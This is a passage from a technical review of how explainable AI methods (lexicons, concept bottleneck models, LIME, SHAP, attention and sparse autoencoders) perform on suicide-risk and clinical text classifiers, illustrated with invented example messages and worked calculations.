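The same weight may not suit everyone either. In *Explainable AI for Suicide Risk Detection*, Grimland, Liberman and colleagues analysed the Sahar chats by age and gender and found that loneliness predicted suicidal thoughts only in callers over 40. If Ruth were 15 and loneliness had a weight of zero at her age, she would score 0.29. A developer can add terms for combinations such as age and loneliness, but each one makes the sum harder to follow. With 20 factors and several age groups, some differences will also appear by chance.

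### Weights learned from clinicians' notes

Biscoe, Leightley and Murphy (2025), in *Developing a Tool for Identifying Clinical Risk From Free-Text Clinical Records*, applied logistic regression to 20,342 notes about 582 patients of a British mental health charity for veterans. Clinicians had rated each patient's risk as high or low. The researchers read 5,000 of the notes and highlighted words that indicated risk, words about somebody else's risk, and words a computer was likely to misinterpret, such as "death" in "the TV show had death". They deleted the last two groups and kept the 500 terms most informative about the rating.

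The terms that most raised the predicted risk included "suicidal thoughts", "hopeless", "impulsive" and "previous attempts". "Supportive family" and "engaged in treatment" lowered it. Biscoe and colleagues are encouraged that these terms match the criteria the charity's clinicians use. But the clinicians who wrote the notes also gave the ratings, and another of the strongest terms was "risk to self". A clinician who writes that has more or less stated her rating, so the tool may partly rely on conclusions already written in the notes.

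Logistic regression was right 97.7% of the time when the researchers compared methods on the training notes, but only 73.4% of the time on the final test. For the comparison, they split the notes at random, so the model could be trained and checked on notes about the same patient. The final test used patients the model had never seen. That difference probably explains much of the drop, because a model can learn to recognise a patient's circumstances or a clinician's favourite phrases. About half the notes in the final test were high-risk, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

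### Phrases out of context

All of these tools can go wrong when a phrase means something different in its sentence. Suppose a lexicon lists "want to die" under passive ideation:

| Message | Lexicon | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't want to die, I just want the panic to stop." | Passive ideation | The writer denies it |
| "My brother texted me 'I want to die' and I don't know what to say." | Passive ideation | Not about the writer, but the brother may need help |
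| "In my first year here I used to want to die." | Passive ideation | In the past |
| "I'd be fine with there being no tomorrow." | Nothing | Passive ideation |

The failure in the last row can be the most dangerous. If Ruth had used that row's wording instead of "I'm sorry I woke up", the detector would have missed her passive ideation and given her a score of 0.17.

Text searches can also produce errors in conversations. Suppose a counsellor asks, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" and the caller answers "no". Software that searches both sides of the chat wrongly marks active ideation. Searching only the caller's side avoids that error but misses everyone who answers "yes".

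Counts also rise with length, since people who write more have more chances to use a listed phrase. In the veterans' records, high-risk notes averaged 473 words and low-risk notes 376. Developers can adjust for length by dividing the counts by the number of words, but a single clear statement of intent then contributes less in a long conversation.

Rules can fix some of this. Anian has rules meant to suppress false alarms from negation, quotation, exaggeration and talk about other people. It made no mistakes in a test with 233 prepared examples, but Wang and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean it would catch everyone at risk in real use. Everyday language is much more varied than 233 examples, and the rules can also hide a risk. For example, a negation rule could suppress an alarm for "I'm not going to kill myself tonight", even though a counsellor would still ask whether the person might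 do so later.

Signals of 0 and 1 also can't distinguish a plan Ruth denies from one she never mentions, since both count as 0. A developer can add "plan denied" as a separate signal with a negative weight, much like the protective phrases in Sahar's lexicon. The developer would need to keep that weight small, because some people deny a plan they have.

Despite these faults, a lexicon never misses a phrase on its list. Low and colleagues point out that even a very accurate deep learning model can miss an obvious word, such as "anorexia" in a message about eating problems. Low (2024), in *Speech and text psychometrics*, therefore values the lexicon as a baseline guaranteed to flag certain high-risk language. A service could use both a model and a lexicon, and send a message to a reviewer if either flags it.

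### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model replaces the phrase list with a neural network that reads the whole message and estimates the probability that each named concept is present. A second part of the model then computes the outcome from those estimates alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name in 2020 and tested the design on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. For a crisis detector, the concepts can be clinical signals and the second part can be the additive formula above.

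For Tom's message about his friend, the network might put active ideation at 0.95 and preparation at 0.90. With the same invented weights, the log-odds are −4.0 + (2.0 × 0.95) + (1.6 × 0.90) = −0.66, and the score is 0.34. A reviewer who sets preparation to 0 lowers the score to 0.11. Ideally she wouldn't need to, because a network that has seen enough examples, unlike a phrase list, can learn that a friend's letters are not the writer's preparation.

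The disadvantage is that the reviewer can inspect only the second step. She can see that preparation added 1.44 to the log-odds, but not why the network marked preparation. With a lexicon, she can look up the phrase that matched. A concept bottleneck model has to produce evidence spans separately, and those spans may not show what the network relied on, even though the sum is exact.

Developers can train the two parts in three ways:

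- **Independently.** The network learns to predict the concepts, and the second part learns from concept labels that humans gave. A reviewer's corrections then work well, because the second part has only ever seen clean zeros and ones.
- **In sequence.** The network learns first, and the second part then learns from the network's estimates. It can give less weight to a concept that the network often gets wrong.
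- **Jointly.** Both parts learn at once, and the developer chooses how much errors in the concepts count compared with errors in the outcome. This often predicts the outcome best. If concept errors count for very little, however, the "concepts" can drift away from their names until the model is an ordinary opaque one with labels on it.

All three need texts in which somebody has marked every concept. Marking Low and Ghosh's 49 factors in 16,000 conversations would take 784,000 separate judgements, compared with about 3,000 phrases to check for the lexicon. That workload is a strong reason to borrow a short list of concepts from an existing questionnaire.

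In 2022, Thong Nguyen and colleagues built detectors that had to base their decisions, to varying degrees, on the nine symptoms in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. When trained on one set of social media posts and tested on another, these detectors did substantially better than a standard network. A likely reason is that an unconstrained network learns features of one forum, such as its slang or common topics, that don't help elsewhere, whereas poor sleep and loss of interest are signs of depression on any forum.

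### Signals that are not on the list

A bottleneck works only if its list of signals suits the purpose. Ruth's message shows three PHQ-9 symptoms: low mood, poor sleep and thoughts of being better off dead. Tom's shows only the last. The questionnaire has no separate items for intent, plans or preparation, so a detector that counted PHQ-9 symptoms would rank Ruth above Tom. That might be reasonable for detecting depression, but bad for deciding who to call first.

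The invented model also has gaps. For example, it has no weight for agitation, which was a much stronger indicator than depression in the Harvard study of weekly risk. If someone wrote three pages about pacing the room all night, the score would rise only by the 0.4 in log-odds for poor sleep. The reviewer would see no sign of the omission, because every signal listed on her screen would be correct.

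The developer could add agitation, but she can't list everything. She could also let the model use some information from the text without passing it through the named signals. This bypass usually improves accuracy, but the list then no longer accounts for the whole decision. If the screen shows how much the bypass added, a reviewer can see when the named signals don't explain the score.

### Concept leakage

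Information can get past the bottleneck even when nobody has built a bypass. Suppose again that many of the high-risk training chats mentioned the night, which is not on the list of concepts. During joint training, the network can learn to give hopelessness a value of 0.80 in an ordinary hopeless message and 0.99 in one that mentions the night. The screen shows "hopelessness: present" for both. If the second part has learned a weight of 10 for hopelessness, the hidden difference of 0.19 adds 1.9 to the log-odds, more than preparation adds in Tom's case.

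Researchers call this concept leakage. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated it in 2021 by training a model to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, whether the image showed a 4 and whether it showed a 5. They used only images of other digits, so the right answer to both questions was always no and the concepts should have been useless. The model still did better than chance, because the exact values of its "no" answers carried information about the digit.

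Leakage makes corrections to a clinical detector unreliable. Suppose a reviewer reads an ordinary hopeless message, agrees with the detector, and confirms hopelessness by raising its value from 0.80 to 1. The log-odds rise by 2.0, as if the message had mentioned the night, even though she added no new information.

A developer can test for leakage by rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 and measuring accuracy again. If accuracy falls sharply, the exact values probably contained information besides the named signals. Independent training with rounded values prevents most of this leakage, but rounding also discards uncertainty. Messages with hopelessness values of 0.55 and 0.99 would then count the same, although the reviewer would want to read the first one herself.

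## Can word-level explanations recover the signals from an opaque classifier?

Many developers already have an accurate opaque classifier and don't want to rebuild it around named signals. They can keep it and add a feature attribution method, which estimates how much each word contributed to a score. They hope the highlighted words will help a reviewer identify signals such as hopelessness or active ideation.

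Suppose an opaque classifier gives a score of 0.60 to a message of two words, "No hope". The developer can't find the reason in the network's millions of numbers, but she can delete words and score what remains. (The scores are invented.)

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.15 |
| "Hope" | 0.05 |
| "No hope" | 0.60 |

Neither word changes the score much on its own, and "hope" lowers it slightly. The combination raises the score to 0.60, and is also what expresses hopelessness.

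### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) turns experiments like this into a list of word weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier. For a text, the software takes four steps:

1. It makes many copies of the message, each with some words deleted at random.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy.
3. It gives more importance to copies that are closer to the original.
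4. It fits a small additive model to the scores, using only a few words. The weights of those words are the explanation.

In the fourth step the software looks for the additive model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is one of the copies, f(z) is the classifier's score for it, g(z) is the additive model's estimate of that score, and π(z) is the copy's importance. Unlike a detector that is interpretable by design, g only approximates the classifier, and only for texts close to this message.

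If the four versions of "No hope" count equally, the best fit starts at −0.025 and adds 0.30 for "no" and 0.20 for "hope". This gives the full message 0.475 instead of the classifier's 0.60, and the other three estimates are also off by 0.125. Weighting the full message more heavily would improve its estimate but worsen others, because an additive model can't represent an effect that depends on both words appearing together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a classifier behaves like this even close to the message, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. They suggest showing users how well the small model fits, and a reviewer would need that information here.

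LIME can still expose a bad classifier. One classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A crisis detector could similarly learn to rely on the wording of an intake form.

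### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the method Thomas used on the German helpline chats, divides up a score by a rule from game theory. Imagine adding the words of a message one at a time and noting how much the score changes as each arrives. The change depends on which words are already there, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the formula for this average, the Shapley value of word i:

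φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the words other than word i, including the empty one. The message has n words, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the score for those words alone. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

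With two words there are two orders, so each change counts for half:

- "no": ½ × (0.15 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.30
- "hope": ½ × (0.05 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.15) = 0.20

The two values add up to 0.50, the difference between the scores for the full message and the empty one. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that only Shapley values satisfy both this and two other reasonable conditions: an absent word gets zero, and a word's value never falls when the model changes so that the word contributes more. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee all three properties.

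The sum is exact, but the individual word values don't show the signal. SHAP has split the phrase's effect evenly between its two words, and the output doesn't show that the effect comes from their combination. A reviewer who sees "hope +0.20" may therefore conclude that the classifier treats hope as a sign of danger, although the word alone lowers the score.

The software also has to approximate when messages are longer. Tom's original message has 19 words and therefore 524,288 subsets. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, scores only a sample of them. It then fits an additive model, as LIME does, but chooses the weights so that the result estimates the Shapley values. The software must also substitute something for the missing words. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent of one another, but words in a sentence are not independent.

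### Gradients and attention

Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), needs access to the inside of the network. It starts from a neutral input, such as blank text, and moves in small steps towards the numbers that represent the message. At each step it measures how strongly the score responds to each input, then adds up the responses. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the contributions again sum to the difference between the message's score and the neutral input's score. But the 2017 paper states that it does not address interactions between inputs, so "no hope" would be a problem for this method too.

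Attention weights take less extra computation to obtain because the network already calculates them. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, they set how much each word draws on the others. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights are poor explanations. They found that very different sets of weights could lead to equivalent predictions, so no single set could be identified as the reason for a prediction.

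Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and changed the weights as if they were independent of the model. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only one, a position *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) sums up as "existence does not entail exclusivity". That may be true, but one of several possible explanations is not enough for an auditor who wants to know why Tom's message scored so low. Bastings and Filippova, cited in *Order in the Court* (2021), ask why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when other methods already measure how much each input matters.

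### Three tests of faithfulness

Any of these methods can produce a convincing list of words, so the list needs testing against the classifier. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of datasets for judging explanations, defines two measures. Suppose an opaque classifier gives Tom's message 0.40 and the explanation highlights "killing myself".

- **Comprehensiveness** is the fall in the score after deleting the highlighted words. If the rest of the message scores 0.15, it is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. A high figure suggests that the words mattered.
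- **Sufficiency** is the fall after keeping only the highlighted words. If "killing myself" alone scores 0.35, it is 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05. A low figure suggests that those words were enough.

On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues measured comprehensiveness, which is how much a classifier's score falls when the highlighted words are removed. The average was 0.19 for LIME, 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for a baseline of random words. Attention's highlights therefore affected the score less than LIME's, but they agreed better with the words that people had marked as evidence (0.42 against 0.28, on a scale up to 1).

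Deletion tests have their own problems. If Tom had stated his suicidal thoughts twice, deleting one statement might barely change the score even though the classifier had used both. Deleting words also breaks the text, which may itself lower the score. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an add-on that detects altered texts and changes the classifier's output for them. On one dataset, the add-on raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the classifier's performance on normal text. An auditor would do better to make natural edits, such as changing Tom's first sentence to "I keep thinking about my exams", and to run the test herself instead of accepting a vendor's figure.

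The third test is to repeat the explanation. LIME and Kernel SHAP both sample at random, so two runs on the same message can give different weights. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures this noise by explaining the same 120 cases with several random seeds, then checks whether changing how the data represent age changes the explanation by more than the noise. Kernel SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than the noise in all six conditions, but LIME's did in only two. In the other four, a researcher who hadn't measured the noise could have mistaken it for a finding. The study used a numerical feature, and the noise may be quite different for text.

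Taking more samples reduces that noise, but it doesn't help when the explanation changes because the developer has retrained the classifier. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) measures this change by averaging the explanations from several training runs and calculating how closely each run's explanation correlates with the average. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. Its evidence on text is weaker than its title suggests. In ten slightly altered copies of a small language model, 88% of neighbouring word pairs swapped places in the attention ranking more than 10% of the time. With retraining, the reported instability was only 14.5%, and the paper calls that evidence preliminary. Still, people in crisis often express hopelessness, isolation and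 a wish to die in the same chat, so two equally accurate classifiers could learn to rely on different signals.

### The German helpline classifier

Thomas's study is a good test case because clinically trained people labelled the chats and the classifier was never given a list of signals. The dataset had 1,348 sessions, 1,011 for training and 337 for testing. Three raters practised on 50 other conversations, rated the sessions independently on the Columbia scale, and settled disagreements by discussion. One network converted each message into numbers, and a second processed those numbers in order so that the classification could reflect how a session developed.

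| Class | Sensitivity | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not suicidal | 100% | 97% | 0.96 |
| Suicidal ideation | 65% | 71% | 0.85 |
| Advanced suicidal engagement | 72% | 69% | 0.87 |

Overall accuracy was 79%, compared with 61% for an older design based on fixed word vectors. Most of the difficulty was in separating ideation from advanced engagement, which is roughly the difference between Ruth and Tom. The real figures may be lower, because Thomas used accuracy on the test sessions to decide when to stop training. Some of the printed confidence intervals are also wrong. For example, the one for ideation runs from 0.97 to 0.86, which excludes the reported AUC of 0.85.

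The classifier's Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the actual classes, was 0.10, a 44% improvement on the older design's 0.18. But the score depends on how well a classifier separates the classes as well as on its calibration, so it can be fairly good even when the probabilities have the calibration problem that led Thomas to recommend recalibration.

SHAP linked suicidal ideation to self-reference, negation, low self-esteem, an emphasis on problems, and isolation. Advanced engagement had similar features, plus absolutist language and frequent references to lethal methods and injuries. Some of these come close to clinical signals, but SHAP assigns values to fragments of text, and a person has to recognise "low self-esteem" in them. The list also describes each class as a whole, while a reviewer needs the reasons for one session's classification.

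To protect the young people's privacy, Thomas illustrates individual explanations with invented sessions. In the example of advanced engagement, a girl whose boyfriend has left her wants to die "right now", but writes that she has no specific plan and would never have the courage. The explanation highlights her references to herself, her wish to die and words with negative sentiment. A counsellor can't tell from such highlights whether the classifier recognised that she was denying a plan.

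A typing error in the German phrase for "broke up" raises a similar problem. The misspelled word received little weight, which Thomas presents first as evidence that the model is robust to typing errors and later as evidence that it does not fully capture misspelled language. The low weight is compatible with both interpretations. Correcting the spelling and scoring the session again would show whether the classifier had missed the break-up.

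### Word weights on hospital notes

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) examined LIME on longer documents. They trained a language model on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether the patient's stay was longer than the median, then ran three demonstrations.

In the first, they deleted LIME's ten highest-ranked words one by one from each of 20 summaries. The model's confidence fell sharply after the first one or two deletions and hardly changed after the third or fourth. Deleting random words had a weaker, more gradual effect. LIME had found words that influenced the model, but a reviewer who gave all ten equal attention would mostly be reading words with little influence.

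In the second demonstration, the researchers counted the words LIME chose. The 200 words in the top-ten lists included many underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "your". After the researchers filtered these out, medical terms such as "pain", "blood" and "ureteral" ranked highest. Filtering is risky because "no" is the most important word in "no suicidal thoughts". A list of single words also breaks up terms such as "chronic kidney disease". Miok and colleagues recommend explaining whole phrases or medical concepts instead, but they did not test whether this worked better.

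The paper treats the underscores as a weakness of LIME, but the model may have relied on them. If so, LIME's explanation was faithful and revealed a fault in the model, as it did with "Posting" in the posts about religion. The paper doesn't report the model's accuracy, so it is hard to tell whether LIME or the model was at fault.

For the third demonstration, they wrote a short, realistic note and used LIME to generate 500 versions with words missing. The model gave 86 of them (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes" and still scored 0.778. LIME fits its explanation to scores like these, so the explanation partly describes how the model behaves on text that no doctor would write. The finding would be more informative if the paper gave the score for the intact note. If that was also about 0.78, the missing words may not have affected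 the prediction.

Miok and colleagues also warn that LIME's results vary between runs. They infer this from its random sampling and did not measure it.

### Adding up words by symptom

Shapley values can be added, so a developer could sum the values for "no" and "hope" and report 0.50 for the phrase. But someone first has to decide which words belong together and what to call them. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this for interviews about psychosis, a state in which people lose touch with reality, for example by hearing voices.

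They used 943 transcripts from 581 people aged 12 to 30, collected at 24 sites. In these interviews, clinicians ask standard questions in a fixed order about 15 groups of symptoms, such as suspiciousness or ideas of guilt. CHiRPE works in four steps:

1. Software matches the interviewer's questions to the standard ones and cuts the transcript into symptom domains.
2. A language model rewrites each segment as a short summary in the third person.
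3. A classifier labels each summary as high-risk or healthy, and the majority decides the label for the whole transcript.
4. SHAP values the words in each summary, and the software averages the values by domain.

A reviewer then sees a bar for each symptom domain instead of hundreds of coloured words. The clinicians in the study preferred the bars.

With the standard BERT language model as its classifier, CHiRPE was about 91% accurate, compared with 84% for the same model on whole transcripts. Since 84% of the transcripts came from high-risk people, always answering "high-risk" would have done about as well as that baseline. The improvement is clearer in another version, ClinicalBERT, whose specificity rose from 40% to 81% while its sensitivity fell from 96% to 93%. Nearly all of BERT's gain came from dividing the transcript, since segmentation alone gave 92% accuracy and summaries alone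 gave 81%. In this case, organising the text by clinical concept made the classifier more accurate as well as easier to explain.

However, the domains come from the interview rather than from SHAP. A long bar for "ideas of guilt" means that words in the summary of that part of the interview raised the predicted risk. Those words could have been pronouns, so the bar doesn't establish that the person feels guilty. The bars also don't quite match the final decision, because each segment has one vote no matter how strongly its words point to high risk. Any mistake in a summary also carries over into the explanation, because the classifier doesn't use the original answers.

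A crisis line could use the same approach if its counsellors asked the Columbia questions in a recognisable form. But Ruth and Tom wrote to a chatbot without being asked anything, so software couldn't sort their words by question. It would have to detect the signals first, a step the word-level explanation was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Does an explanation added afterwards have to be wrong?

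Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful to it. If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user who can't tell which 10% is wrong can't rely on any particular explanation, and so can't rely on the model either.

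Even a simple model that perfectly matched a classifier's outputs could misidentify its signals, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to explain COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A simple model of a crisis detector could likewise use loneliness to reproduce scores that the detector bases on references to the night. Rudin would call such accounts "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

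The first argument is strongest against a simple model meant to replace the whole classifier. A Shapley value has a narrower purpose. The 0.30 for "no" is a correct average of the effect of adding that word in the invented classifier, but it doesn't show that the effect depends on "hope". It is better described as incomplete than wrong, although an incomplete explanation can mislead a reviewer just as badly. She can also test individual explanations by editing the message, so she doesn't have to accept or reject them all.

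Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that approximate explanations can still be useful. Doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons often don't match how they reached a judgement. In one experiment the paper cites, explanations helped people predict how changing a model's input would change its output, which is useful to an auditor. But Hatherley and colleagues concede that a justification which differs from the real reason can't reliably guide action. If a manager says he rejected a proposal for lack of money, but really feared for his own position, he won't approve it when the money arrives. A reviewer has the same problem if she corrects a listed reason that the classifier never used.

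*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes the more modest claim that explanations of single decisions can supply hypotheses to test. The evidence from text fits this claim fairly well. "Posting" was a useful clue because the researchers then looked at the training data and found the fault.

Other replies question Rudin's preferred alternative, a model that is interpretable by design. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) points out that researchers have presented several designs, chiefly attention, as interpretable and later found their explanations unfaithful. Concept leakage is a similar failure. Rudin also argues that simple models usually match complex ones, but limits the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of previous arrests. A chat has no such features until something extracts them. On the Israeli helpline, a method that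 extracted them by counting phrases missed about twice as many suicidal chats as the opaque network.

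## Can clinical signals be read from a model's internal features?

An opaque classifier has to extract information from a chat to score it. If that information includes hopelessness, a developer could look for it inside the network instead of writing a phrase list or asking people to label thousands of messages. This is difficult because a layer of the network holds only several hundred numbers for each piece of text, and no single number represents hopelessness alone.

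### Why single neurons mix meanings

Each of those numbers is the activation of one neuron. A language model represents far more concepts than a layer has neurons, so there can't be a separate neuron for each concept. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2026) starts from the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the model represents each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across all the neurons, and the patterns overlap. A neuron that belongs to several patterns then responds to several unrelated things.

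Here is an invented layer with two neurons and three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 1 | 0 |
| Poor sleep | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Family conflict | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A message that expresses both hopelessness and poor sleep produces the sum of their patterns, which is 0.5 on neuron 1 and 0.87 on neuron 2. Someone who looks only at neuron 1 sees 0.5, which could equally mean hopelessness alone at half strength. The overlap does little harm when only a few concepts are present at once, because most combinations can still be distinguished by looking at the whole pattern.

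### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to recover the concepts from the mixture. Its encoder turns the layer's activations, x, into a longer list of features. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from those features:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, which is never negative. The encoder learns the weights eᵢ and the offset bᵢ, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The decoder learns a direction dᵢ for each feature and a constant c. If every direction has length 1, training minimises:

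‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total activation of the features, and the developer sets its strength, λ.

In the invented layer, setting the hopelessness and poor sleep features to 1 each reconstructs the values 0.5 and 0.87 exactly. Setting hopelessness to 2, poor sleep to 2 and family conflict to 1 gives the same result, because this adds 1 to each feature and equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Training favours the first solution because its penalty is 2λ, compared with 5λ for the second.

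A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations, setting the rest to zero. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) uses a TopK autoencoder to expand 768 activations into 6,144 features, with only 8 active for any token (a word or part of a word).

The autoencoder learns features without predefined concepts, so unlike a concept bottleneck model, it needs no labelled texts. But its features are unnamed and may not include the signals a clinician wants. To name a feature, a developer usually collects the passages that activate it most strongly and asks a language model what they have in common.

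### CAST

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, built a sparse autoencoder into a risk classifier. Their method, CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning), aims to stop a classifier from relying on how a hospital formats its notes. They used intensive care patients' discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital, to predict who would die within 30 days of leaving. The data covered 49,832 admissions and about 1,830 deaths (3.7%).

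They first trained the autoencoder on 200,000 clinical notes. It had 8,192 features, and at most 64 could be active for each token.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google language model, then labelled each feature using the ten passages with the strongest activation. It described the feature, put it in one of seven categories and classified it as related or unrelated to mortality. It also proposed medical search terms, which software looked up in the ICD-10 list of diagnosis codes. Gemini could assign only codes found by this search, which ruled out made-up codes.

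Many features responded to line breaks, list markers or the placeholders that replace patients' names and dates. Mu and Chen ran the labelling three times and suppressed a feature only if it was labelled each time as a formatting or de-identification artefact and as unrelated to mortality. About half of the features labelled as artefacts at least once met this standard.

To suppress the artefacts, CAST subtracts their contribution from the activations of each token:

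new x = x − Σ zⱼ dⱼ

The sum covers only the artefact features, and zⱼ is the activation of feature j. Mu and Chen then trained the later layers of the network on the altered activations. Subtracting preserves clinical information that the autoencoder failed to capture, but it also preserves any artefacts it missed, which no feature on the list will account for.

### Attributing a prediction to features

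After training, CAST estimates how much each feature contributed to a patient's score:

Aⱼ = Σₜ zₜⱼ × (gₜ · dⱼ)

The sum runs over the tokens t of the note, and zₜⱼ is the activation of feature j at token t. The gradient gₜ measures how quickly the log-odds of death would change if the activations at that token changed slightly. Multiplying it by dⱼ gives the rate of change along the feature's direction.

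Suppose a feature for palliative care has an activation of 2.0 at a single token, and the log-odds rise by 0.15 per unit of activation. Its attribution is 2.0 × 0.15 = 0.30, so removing the feature should lower the log-odds by about 0.30. This estimate is approximate because the rate of change may vary as the activation is reduced to zero.

The exact alternative, removing each feature in turn and rerunning the classifier, would take thousands of runs per note. Mu and Chen did this for about 180 features in each of 30 notes and compared the results with the formula's estimates. The average rank correlation was 0.976, so the formula put the features in almost the same order. Its estimated effect sizes were less accurate, with an average error equal to 38% of the average effect, so a reviewer can trust the ranking more than the individual numbers.

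The check tests the arithmetic but not whether Gemini's feature names are accurate. The correlation would still be 0.976 if Gemini had labelled the palliative care feature "poor sleep".

### Did CAST predict deaths better?

The table compares AUCs for ordinary training and for CAST with two kinds of autoencoder, TopK and Matryoshka. The Matryoshka autoencoder arranges its features from broad to specific. The layer is where in the network Mu and Chen inserted the autoencoder.

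| Language model and layer | Ordinary training | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

CAST had a higher AUC in five of the eight comparisons, and four of those gains were statistically significant. F1, which combines precision and sensitivity in one number between 0 and 1, rose in all eight comparisons at a threshold of 0.5, in one case from 0.20 to 0.32. But when Mu and Chen chose the best threshold for each model on separate validation data, none of the F1 gains was significant. Much of the improvement at 0.5 therefore seems to come from a shift in the predicted probabilities rather than from better separation of the patients who died.

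Those probabilities were still far too inaccurate for clinical use. The average gap between predicted and observed risk fell in seven comparisons, but even the best CAST version in the table was off by 13 percentage points. Its Brier score was 0.051, worse than the 0.035 that would result from assigning every patient the test set's death rate of 3.6%.

Mu and Chen also tried deleting the visible artefacts from the notes before training. With ClinicalBERT at layer 11, this gave an AUC of 0.855, almost the same as the better CAST version's. Deletion worked less well in some other set-ups, but a developer should try it first because it is much simpler.

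The best evidence that the labels have some value comes from another experiment. Mu and Chen blocked equal numbers of features that Gemini had labelled artefacts and features it had labelled mortality-related. Blocking the artefacts improved the predictions, and blocking the mortality-related features made them worse.

### Who checked the labels?

No clinician took part in labelling the features, which Mu and Chen acknowledge as a limitation. The three labelling runs agreed fairly well (kappa between 0.71 and 0.81), but all three used the same language model and could easily repeat its mistakes. Gemini also judged more than 70% of the features to be related to mortality, so an auditor who read only those would still have to read most of the features.

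Some of the published labels look wrong. One table labels feature 6730 "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, and lists it among the features that raise the predicted risk of death. A longer table describes it as new or worsening symptoms. The example passage there mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which sounds like standard advice to surgical patients on when to call a doctor. If so, the feature detects the kind of boilerplate that CAST is supposed to remove.

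Feature 4415 raised the predicted risk even more. It responds to descriptions of a soft abdomen, often with normal bowel sounds. These findings are usually reassuring, but the diagnosis code attached to the feature, R19.1, means abnormal bowel sounds. Searching the official list ensures that a code exists, but the code may still not match what the feature responds to.

A feature can be labelled correctly and still depend on how one hospital words its records. The features that most lowered the predicted risk responded to the line "activity status: ambulatory - independent". Being able to walk unaided is a good sign, but these features might not activate on notes from a hospital that records this in different words.

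Mu and Chen's second test set, 42,548 notes from the older MIMIC-III database, came from the same hospital as the first, and the notes used to train the autoencoder included many from MIMIC-III. They acknowledge that this does not test how well CAST works in a new setting. The main reason to suppress formatting artefacts is that they may not carry over to other hospitals, and they have not yet shown that suppressing them helps there.

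### Risk topics in suicidal-ideation detectors

Ghanadian and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a problem closer to that of Ruth and Tom, detecting suicidal ideation. They trained a small language model, ALBERT, on Reddit posts from a University of Maryland dataset. They trained a second copy on 30% of the real data plus ChatGPT-written posts on neglected topics. They then used an autoencoder with 4,096 features to analyse each detector's last layer.

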